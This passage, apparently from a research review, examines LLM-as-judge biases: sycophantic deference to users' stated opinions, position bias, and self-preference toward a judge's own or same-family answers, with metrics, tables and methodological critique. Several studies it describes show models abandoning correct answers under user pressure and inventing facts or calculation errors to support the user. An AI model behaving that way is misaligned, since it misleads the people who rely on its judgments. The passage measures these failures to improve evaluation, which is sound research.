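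The order of the answers may explain part of the difference. The side-by-side prompt labels them "First Response" and "Second Response", and Kim and Khashabi don't report randomizing them or running both orders. If the model's own answer always came first, a preference for the first answer would have lowered the rate at which it accepted the opposing one. Position bias might also explain the odd result for GPT-4o mini, which strongly favored the second option in the swap tests on news summaries. If the opposing answer came second, this model would accept it more often side by side even if it had no tendency to defer to users.

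Self-preference is another possible cause, because one of the two answers was the judge's own, and the errors are consistent with it. Side by side, the models failed to adopt the other answer 44% of the time when it was right, and adopted it 31% of the time when it was wrong. In conversation, these figures were 34% and 45%. Assuming that both sets of questions were about equally hard, the models leaned toward their own first answer side by side and toward the user in conversation. A preference for the first position could also explain the lean toward their own answer. A third model could judge the same pairs, in both orders, to show how much of the lean remains when neither answer is the judge's own.

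The most serious problem may be that the instructions differed. The side-by-side prompt told the model to analyze both lines of reasoning before its verdict, whereas the conversation asked only for a letter. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that this difference alone had a large effect. They took questions that six models had answered correctly and added a wrong opinion, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by an option. The table shows how often each model adopted the user's answer.

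| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% |

The average fell 11 points, from 26% to 15%. Kim and Khashabi found that side-by-side judging reduced wrongful changes of mind by a similar amount, 14 points, so reasoning first could account for most of their result. However, the models and questions differ, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet deferred more after reasoning.

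A written analysis doesn't prove that a judge was independent, though a developer who reads only the analysis may find it convincing. When reasoning increased deference, Feng and colleagues found that the models supported the user's answer with calculation errors and invented facts. On questions with no correct answer, the models left out the other side.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) also found that demanding a short reply can make a model defer more to the user. When a user argued for a wrong option, Llama 3.1 8B adopted it 59.5% of the time. When the user's message also told it to reply with only a letter, the rate was 80.1%.

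The wording of the objection mattered even more than the format in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. When the user's message asked the model to assess the other answer but gave only its letter, the models accepted that answer 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they accepted it 84.5% of the time and abandoned 76% of their right answers. Neither message contained an argument. The gap between the two wordings was about 60 points, compared with 12.5 points between the conversation and the side-by-side version.

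### Three ways to request the answer

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, kept the conversation and changed the form of the final answer. Their test, called SycoLens, replays a short exchange to eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The model has already given a verdict, for example that it was morally acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it. The user then adds one line and asks for a final answer. A matched control leaves out that line and keeps everything else identical, so

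effect = share of verdicts that change with the line − share that change without it

This control matters because models sometimes change their verdicts without any pressure. The least stable case was Claude Haiku 4.5 on long arithmetic problems, where it changed its verdict 26% of the time.

Some of the lines state the opposite opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Others challenge the model without naming a verdict, such as "I don't think your answer is right." Depending on the format, the model must then reply freely and end with its verdict, answer yes or no, or choose between "wrong" and "acceptable", each marked with a letter. Huang and Zhang call the last format forced choice. It asks the model to choose between two verdicts on one action, which is simpler than choosing between two competing answers.

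Opinions and challenges affected different models. These are some of the effects on 240 moral questions when the models replied freely, in percentage points:

| Model | Stated opinion | Bare challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How much a stated opinion moved a model had practically no rank correlation with how much a challenge moved it (−0.01). Some of the newest models barely moved. Opus 5 showed almost no effect of a stated opinion, and GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays in the main test.

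To compare the formats, Huang and Zhang calculated how much of an effect disappears when the model can't reply freely:

attenuation = 1 − (effect with a restricted reply / effect with a free reply)

The bare challenge moved Haiku 4.5 by 21.7 points in free replies but 4.2 in yes/no replies, an attenuation of about 0.81. Averaged over the yes/no and forced-choice formats, attenuation was 0.33 higher for the bare challenge than for the stated opinion. For several models, the effect of an opinion did not shrink. When the user claimed to be certain, for instance, Sonnet 4.6 moved about 15 points more in the yes/no format than in free replies.

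This makes forced choice look less promising as a remedy. A user who tells a judge "I think answer B is better" is stating an opinion, and restricting replies reduced sycophancy least under that kind of pressure. The two answers also aren't matched for desirability, because the user has said which one they want.

The smaller effect of a challenge is not clearly an improvement either. Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems with known answers, so they could tell whether a model that changed its answer had corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. Under most of the polite challenges, the share of Sonnet 4.6's free replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to at least 70%, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended on the correct side. For this model, "I don't think your answer is right" worked as a request to check. When the user stated an opinion, Haiku 4.5 instead abandoned right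 answers more often than wrong ones, usually without showing new work. A format that makes models change their answers less often might therefore keep Haiku from abandoning right answers, but it might also keep Sonnet from correcting wrong ones. The moral questions have no answer key, so their results can't show which of these happened when the effect of the challenge shrank.

A restricted format is reasonably safe for measuring how much a user's stated opinion sways a model. The models ranked similarly in all three formats, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. For challenges, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63, so a benchmark that requires a letter may identify different models as the most easily swayed than one that allows free replies.

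A developer should also measure deference on close cases. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times beforehand to see how settled the model's verdict was. The effect of the user's stated opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where the model was divided than on questions where it always gave the same verdict. Sonnet 5 was divided on ten questions, and the user's opinion moved its verdicts on those by 92 points. A judge comparing two answers of nearly equal quality is probably in a similar position. Settled verdicts moved less, but they were so much more common that they still contributed about half of the total effect for the three models that opinions moved most.

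### A drift toward "no"

Yes/no questions have a further problem. Suppose a model has called an action acceptable, and the user disagrees. Suppose also that the user's opinion persuades the model in 20% of cases, and that pressure separately makes it 10 percentage points less likely to say "yes" to anything. The measured effect then depends on the question:

| Question | Reply that counts as a change | Measured rate |
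|---|---|---|
| "Was the action wrong?" | Yes | 20% − 10% = 10% |
| "Was the action acceptable?" | No | 20% + 10% = 30% |

Averaging the two questions gives the true 20%. Huang and Zhang asked both and measured the bias as

β = P(yes to "wrong?") + P(yes to "acceptable?") − 1

A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of the questions, so β is 0. In the example, β falls from 0 to 0.1 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.2.

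Without pressure, β stayed within 6.6 percentage points of zero on the moral questions. Under pressure, it moved clearly toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and line, and toward "yes" in 9. The largest shift was −26.4 points, for Sonnet 4.6 when the user was certain. Using only one of the questions in a benchmark would have made that model's measured deference about 13 points too high or too low, depending on the question.

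When a judge checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, a user's complaint may lead to more "no" verdicts because the judge agrees with the complaint or just because it has become more reluctant to say "yes". A developer can test this by reversing some criteria, for example by asking both whether the reply gives a safe cooking time and whether it fails to give one. Averaging the results from the two wordings doesn't always fully cancel the drift toward "no". If the model already says "no" to one of the questions every time, only its answers to the other can shift, so part of the drift remains in the average.

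Asking a judge to choose between lettered verdicts avoids the words "yes" and "no", but it can introduce order effects. Huang and Zhang balanced the order and the letters and found little effect for most models, but GPT-5 mini favored whichever verdict came last by about 13 points in the forced-choice format.

### Naming an answer

In Huang and Zhang's experiments, the user's opinions name a verdict but the challenges don't. The effect of such a difference can be mistaken for the effect of something else, as Gupta and colleagues found in SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often models give in to objections. SycEval reports that models give in more when the objection comes before their answer than after it. But at the two mildest of its four levels of objection, only the early objection names an answer. The late one says that the model is wrong and asks whether it is sure.

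When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the late objection, models adopted the user's answer 14 to 49 percentage points more often. In three of their five tests, the late objection then had the greater effect, the opposite of what SycEval reports. They tested only small open models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to the models SycEval used, but the flaw is in the prompts and affects any model that takes the test.

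They also moved the instruction to reply with a single letter out of the user's objection and into the original question. On the same 36 questions, this made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often. The change for Qwen3-4B was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two models' changes was. Kim and Khashabi's two prompts differed in a similar way, since only the conversation ended with an instruction to reply with just a letter.

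The audit recommends reporting harmful and helpful changes in a model's answer separately. Kim and Khashabi did this, and without it their results would not show that side-by-side judging also blocked good corrections.

### Questions, assertions and reassurance

Changing the user's message may work better than changing the judge's reply. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into assertions of varying strength. For example, a user might ask whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, state that it is, or say they are convinced that it is. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

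Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored higher by 24% of the scale. Among assertions, convictions produced the most sycophancy and plain statements the least. Part of the gap between questions and assertions is built into the measure, because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. Sycophancy fell much further when a separate model first turned the assertion into a question than when the prompt told the model not to be sycophantic. Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" helped only a little, so hiding that the opinion belongs to the person asking isn't enough.

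However, a question can also carry an opinion. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and had them reply yes or no. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than for the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both versions asked a question, so using a question alone can't protect a judge.

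Parikh's experiment also tested whether mentioning the alternative helps. The table shows how often the models said yes, averaged over requests in which the user asked about each option in turn.

| Prompt | Neutral question | "Luna is the better choice, right?" | "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only Luna | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Names Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |

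Naming both cats made models less likely to agree overall, but it didn't reduce the influence of the user's wording. The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was 27 points with one name and 30 with two. With "maybe?", the models endorsed the two names at rates that add up to 118%, although only one name can be better. Some models may have interpreted the question as whether Luna might be the better choice, and "yes" is a fair answer to that for either cat. A forced choice between the names would prevent that reading, but a judge could still defer to the user by picking whichever name the user prefers.

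These results also conflict on whether confident users get more agreement. Dubois and colleagues found that they do, and Bhalla and Gligorić mostly found the same. But in Parikh's experiment "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model, and in SycoLens a hesitant opinion moved Haiku 4.5 by 36 points while a certain one moved it by 11. Perhaps this is because developers have trained newer models to resist obvious pressure, but the training doesn't carry over to gentler remarks. A developer who tests a judge only with an insistent user could then overestimate its independence.

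### When someone else loses

When a judge wrongly picks the user's favorite answer, it also wrongly rejects another one. A pairwise verdict makes that rejection explicit, which might make the judge less likely to favor the user's choice unfairly.

Moral disputes offer limited evidence on whether models defer less to a user when someone else loses as a result. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only posts whose writers the forum had blamed, so a model that cleared the writer was siding against the forum and, usually, the other person in the conflict. Several of the nine open models cleared the writer more often when the post included a request for reassurance or a description of distress. The other person's loss therefore did not prevent deference, though it may have reduced it.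 Testing that would require a matched version of each story in which nobody else loses.

### Removing or balancing the opinion

If the user's opinion is only a comment on the two answers, a developer can delete it before the judge sees them. This removes useful information if the user knows more than the judge. The developer can't delete the opinion when it is part of the conversation the judge has to assess. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, the judge needs to know this to decide whether a reply corrected the user properly.

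Bhalla and Gligorić tested a prompt that leaves the user's opinion in place but has the model work out two other answers before giving its final one: what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, and what it would say if it ignored the user. On yes/no debate questions, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's S from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user was certain. Just telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made some of them defer more. The longer prompt overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users and, with this prompt, tended to contradict users at every level of confidence.

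A developer could also treat the user's opinion like answer order and average two runs of each comparison, one with the user favoring A and one with the user favoring B. This has the same weakness as averaging over orders, because the opinion may sway the judge more when it supports one answer than when it supports the other. That difference isn't always bias, since an opinion in favor of the better answer deserves more weight.

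## Measurements of self-preference with answer quality controlled

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may be the best. To tell whether a judge is biased, a researcher needs to know both how often it picks its own answers and how often those answers are better.

### Recognizing one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. The judges evaluated summaries of news articles, including their own. In a pairwise test, a judge picked the better of two summaries, one of which it had written. In an individual test, it rated one summary at a time. The researchers also measured recognition both ways, by asking the judge which of two summaries it had written or whether it had written a particular one.

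They then fine-tuned judges, training them further on a small number of examples, to change how well the judges recognized their own summaries. A judge's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. This is initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

The study used both formats but didn't measure their bias in a common unit, so we can't directly compare the results to see which format is more biased. Summaries also have no answer key, so when a judge preferred its own summaries, they may actually have been better.

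### Three estimates

Later studies separate bias from quality in different ways. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is right. The judge's own answer is right on 80 questions, and it picks that answer on 76 of them. Its answer is wrong on the other 20, and it still picks that answer on 12. A researcher then replaces those 20 wrong answers with another model's wrong answers, and the judge picks the replacements 11 times.

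| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often the judge picks itself | (76 + 12) / 100 | 88% |
| Share of those picks that are right | 76 / 88 | 86% |
| How often it picks itself when it is wrong | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| How often it picks another model's wrong answer | 11 / 20 | 55% |
| Surplus for its own wrong answers | 60% − 55% | 5 points |

The same judge can look extremely biased (88%), quite biased (60%) or only slightly biased (5 points).

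### Questions with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the first three quantities. In the study, 11 open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. The tasks were math problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs, so an answer key or a test could determine which answers were right. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

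Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When only one of two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own over an opponent's, it was right 97% of the time in math, 84% on knowledge questions and 85% in programming. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task.

However, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on knowledge questions. Weaker models generally did this less often, so Chen and colleagues concluded that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more biased toward their own answers when they are wrong.

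The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it weights seven opponents equally, no matter how rarely the judge lost to each one. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 100% of the time against five of the opponents, but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Some of the 100% figures probably come from just a few problems, since a model this strong is seldom wrong on a problem that a tiny model such as Llama 3.2 1B gets right.

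### Another model's mistakes

A judge that fails a question may also be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote it. It might then pick its own wrong answer out of confusion and not because it favors itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this with the last quantity in the table:

surplus = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

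The question and the better answer are the same in both cases. The researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to each verdict and averaged them over both orders. If several other models had also failed the question, they averaged over those models too.

A rerun of four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen and Panickssery, used 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the worse answer came from another model. After correction for this, only 51% of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. The table shows how much the correction varied.

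| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Surplus, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

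Some self-preference clearly remains, and the pattern Chen and colleagues found among stronger models partly holds. On knowledge questions, the surplus rose steadily with Qwen 2.5 model size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model to 19.3 for the largest. The math result for Qwen2.5-72B is less certain because it comes from only 20 examples.

The negative result for GPT-4 doesn't show that it was biased against its own summaries, because the substitutes may have been better. They came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers required only that each one lose to the same rival summary according to GPT-5. If GPT-4's summaries lost by more than the substitutes did, the correction subtracted too much. The rerun undermines the claim that ordinary GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored their own summaries, but it didn't include the fine-tuned judges, whose results linked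 self-preference to self-recognition.

This problem is smaller when answers are either right or wrong. Roytburg and colleagues also tried only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. For most judges, the surplus had the same sign as before, though the estimates were noisier.

### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of about equally good answers to questions without an answer key. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

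Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders and without the option of a tie. The researchers defined

bias = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's. One answer is designated the target, and ρ₀ is how often the judge picks the target in both orders.

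Suppose a judge picks its own answer in both orders on 45 of 100 pairs. It also gives a consistent verdict on 70 of 100 pairs written by other models. Each of these 100 pairs counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so ρ₀ is 70/200 = 0.35 and the bias is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10.

| Judge | ρ | ρ₀ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
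| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. The direction of the bias had little to do with ability. LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized the better answer 87% and 84% of the time when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points, yet they had the largest biases in opposite directions.

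Subtracting ρ₀ corrects only for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, because ρ₀, as Yang and colleagues define it, is always half of the judge's consistency rate, as in the example. It does not remove general preferences for a certain length or style, although they believe it does. A judge that favors long answers and also writes long ones will pick its own more often than ρ₀ predicts, even if it would favor them just as much under another model's name. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may prefer a style that it seldom uses itself.

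The pairs may not be equal in quality either. The two graders' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. Human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time, which is fairly good given that the researchers deliberately chose close cases. But if the graders consistently overrated one model's answers, that model would look biased against itself just for disagreeing with them.

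Researchers could check this by having other judges compare the same pairs, much as Ansari and colleagues did with medical answers. If most of those judges also reject Claude's answers, a bias against its own answers isn't needed to explain why Claude rejects them.

### Judges that favor their own family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied the same idea to model families. Their judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and evaluated answers from other models in their own family and from other families, but never their own answers. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts across all judges.

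The researchers tested whether the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers more than the other three judges did. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers would not control for quality, because every judge should favor Qwen's answers if they are better. In the table, support is the percentage of comparisons a family wins, with ties counted as half a win.

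| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Difference between judges | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The Llama figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. The Qwen and Yi judges favored their own families equally, but a test that doesn't control for answer quality makes Qwen look very biased and Yi almost perfectly fair. Yi's answers were the weakest, which hid its judge's bias in that test.

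Measuring bias this way removes any difference in quality that all judges detect, but it can't rule out that the Yi judge detects merits in Yi's answers that the others miss. As a partial check, two people compared a sample of the answers without knowing their source. Accounting for their verdicts didn't reduce the effect, although the two agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

Familiar wording may explain part of self-preference. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token (a word or part of one) in its own family's answers as in other families' answers. When the researchers added this probability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. A judge could therefore favor its own family's answers without recognizing who wrote them. The result doesn't prove that predictable text causes the preference, because whatever makes the text predictable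 may also lead the judge to rate it higher.

Order bias probably hid some of the favoritism. The judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. A judge with a stable preference and independent random errors can't change its verdict on more than 50% of pairs, so these judges were partly choosing by position. Awuni and colleagues counted each changed verdict as a tie, which also discards any sign of family preference on that pair. On pairs with consistent verdicts, the average difference between judges was 21 points instead of 6.7. That probably overstates the overall difference, since these are the pairs where judges have firm preferences.

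### The same texts in several formats

None of the experiments by Chen et al., Roytburg et al., Yang et al. or Awuni et al. compares scoring answers separately with judging them in pairs. Chen et al. list separate scoring among the formats they did not test.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, do make this comparison, with the same texts and judges in each format. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as to use no commas. Nine open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers in four ways:

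- checking one instruction at a time
- checking all the instructions in one request
- estimating what share of the instructions an answer followed
- comparing two answers in both orders, with ties allowed

The researchers turned the results of the first three formats into verdicts by checking which answer scored higher. This gives all four formats a common unit, which the studies of flattery and user opinions mostly lacked. They then took the pairs a model should lose and counted how often the judge gave it a win or a tie. Self-preference is the ratio

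(rate for the judge's own answers) / (average rate for unrelated models' answers)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient toward all answers doesn't get a high ratio, because its leniency raises both rates.

Self-preference appeared in every format but was significantly more severe in pairwise comparisons than in any other. Choosing between two answers doesn't cancel a bonus that only one of them receives, and here it seems to make the bonus larger, the opposite of what a developer would hope for from forced choice. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it appears next to one the judge didn't write, which fits the link between self-recognition and self-preference.

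The measure itself may exaggerate the difference between formats, because a wrongly awarded tie counts as favoring the model that should have lost. Suppose that in both formats the judge wrongly gives the win to its own answers 10% of the time and to unrelated models' answers 5% of the time. If separate scores also produce wrong ties on 40% of pairs, whoever wrote the answers, the results are:

| Format | Rate for own answers | Rate for unrelated answers | Ratio |
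|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, 40% wrong ties | 50% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Pairwise, no wrong ties | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |

The judge favors itself by 5 percentage points in both formats, but the ratio makes the bias look much worse in the pairwise format. The number of ties may well differ this much between formats, since Tripathi and colleagues found far more ties when answers were scored separately on similar formatting rules. Reporting the difference between the two rates alongside the ratio would show how much of the gap comes from ties.

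The comparison also left out GPT-5 and the two Claude models to save money, so it provides little information about the strongest judges. It is still the most direct evidence available on the question, and it does not support the idea that pairwise judging reduces self-preference.

### Checklists

Checking an answer against yes-or-no criteria should leave less room for favoritism than asking which answer is better. Pombal and colleagues tested this on all 12 of their judges, using three sets of criteria. Here the ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models.

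| Judge | IFEval | Programming tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The effect was clearer when judges had to predict whether a program would pass a test.

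GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct. If it wrongly passed only 0.5% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20 would mean that it wrongly passed 10% of the tests its own programs failed. Part of the gap could also come from the confusion that Roytburg and colleagues describe. GPT-5's programs usually fail because GPT-5 misunderstood something, and it may repeat the misunderstanding as a judge. Many of the other models' failures are on problems that GPT-5 can solve. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty, but the ratios in the table don't compare failures on the same problems.

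HealthBench's criteria are more subjective, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. Self-preference changed models' overall scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. So did negative criteria, which describe a fault and subtract points if the judge finds it.

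A majority vote on each IFEval criterion by the largest judge from each of five model families reduced self-preference, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Some bias remained, and voting takes five requests per criterion instead of one.

### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues changed the pairwise prompt to have the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing an overall winner. In four judges with large positive biases, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

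LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for much of this average. Its bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, while bias in the other three fell by less than 20% on average. The researchers did not test the prompt on judges that undervalued their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear whether the prompt makes judges more neutral or just less favorable to themselves.

The 31.5% is the effect of more detailed instructions within the pairwise format, not of a switch to forced choice. Yang and colleagues describe the original method as scoring each answer separately and the new one as taking a majority of five choices. But in both of the prompts they print, the judge sees two answers and must reply with a single letter, A or B. With the new prompt, the judge is meant to make the five smaller decisions silently, so nobody can count the votes or check that it made them.

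The judges still recognized clearly better answers about as well as before. But that test used only pairs at least 2.5 points apart, so it wouldn't reveal a loss of accuracy on closer pairs.

Dividing a judgment into smaller parts doesn't always reduce self-preference. In the IFEval experiment, checking instructions one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking them all together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to justify passing its own failed answer.

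### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that, on average, judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned first. They tested five judges giving only a verdict, then tested the same judges writing a short chain of reasoning first. They also tested five reasoning models, built on similar base models, that wrote much longer chains.

| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
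|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge questions | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Programming | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the reasoning models judged their own answers, so both the judge and the mistakes had changed. The drop from no reasoning to short reasoning is better evidence, but the judges may simply have worked out the right answer more often without becoming less partial.

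Roytburg and colleagues checked by measuring the surplus for the same five judges with and without short reasoning. These averages, in percentage points, come from their results for each judge:

| Task | Surplus without reasoning | Surplus with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Knowledge questions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Programming | 4.8 | 2.1 |

They call the benefit inconsistent, and the math results support that. But the surplus fell for all five judges on knowledge questions and for four of the five on programming, which is more encouraging than their conclusion suggests. The two columns use different numbers of examples (29 and 148 for Qwen2.5-7B in math), and small differences between them therefore mean little.

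Other tests found less benefit. Among the four judges for which Yang and colleagues tried the five-part prompt, asking for an explanation first sometimes slightly increased self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that raising their judges' reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. Reasoning first is still worthwhile when a judge can work out the right answer, because the judge then makes fewer mistakes of every kind. But when two answers are equally good, there is only weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge fairer to other models' answers.

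## Tests of hiding authorship and matching style before judging

A developer can also change the answers the judge sees instead of changing the judge. The closest equivalent of desirability matching is to make two answers alike in wording, tone and length before asking the judge which is better.

### Changing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to hide from judges which answer was their own. Five open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles and explained their choices. Each model then compared its own answers with the other models' on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

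They then had Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the judges better at rejecting their own wrong answers. The table shows the results for four more judges. The first two columns cover only comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Picks the right answer, original | Picks the right answer, two synonyms | Identifies its own text, original | Identifies its own text, two synonyms |
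|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small improved most even though it had rarely identified its own text, so hiding the author probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

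Mahbub and Feng checked whether the judges were reacting to a loss of quality caused by the synonyms. Judges reacted much less to the same changes when the altered answer came from another model. Thirty people also made 2,500 judgments comparing 500 answers with their altered versions and showed no preference for either, so a large loss of quality is unlikely.

A more serious problem is that synonyms were substituted only in the judge's own answer. Any change that makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer raises its accuracy when that answer is wrong and lowers it when that answer is right. DeepSeek-V3's answer was right in 66% of its comparisons. If it became 5 percentage points less likely to choose its own answer in every comparison, its accuracy would gain 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 points and lose 0.66 × 5 = 3.3. Its measured accuracy fell by 2.8% overall, while that of the small Llama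 3.1 8B rose by 5.4%. Six of the nine judges improved overall.

It is also unclear how much self-preference there was to remove. Roytburg and colleagues reran this experiment with three of the judges and compared how often each one chose its own wrong answers with how often it chose other models' wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout chose its own more often, by 6.5 points, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose their own less often. So the judge whose accuracy gained most from the synonyms did not favor its own wrong answers.

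### Rewriting the whole answer

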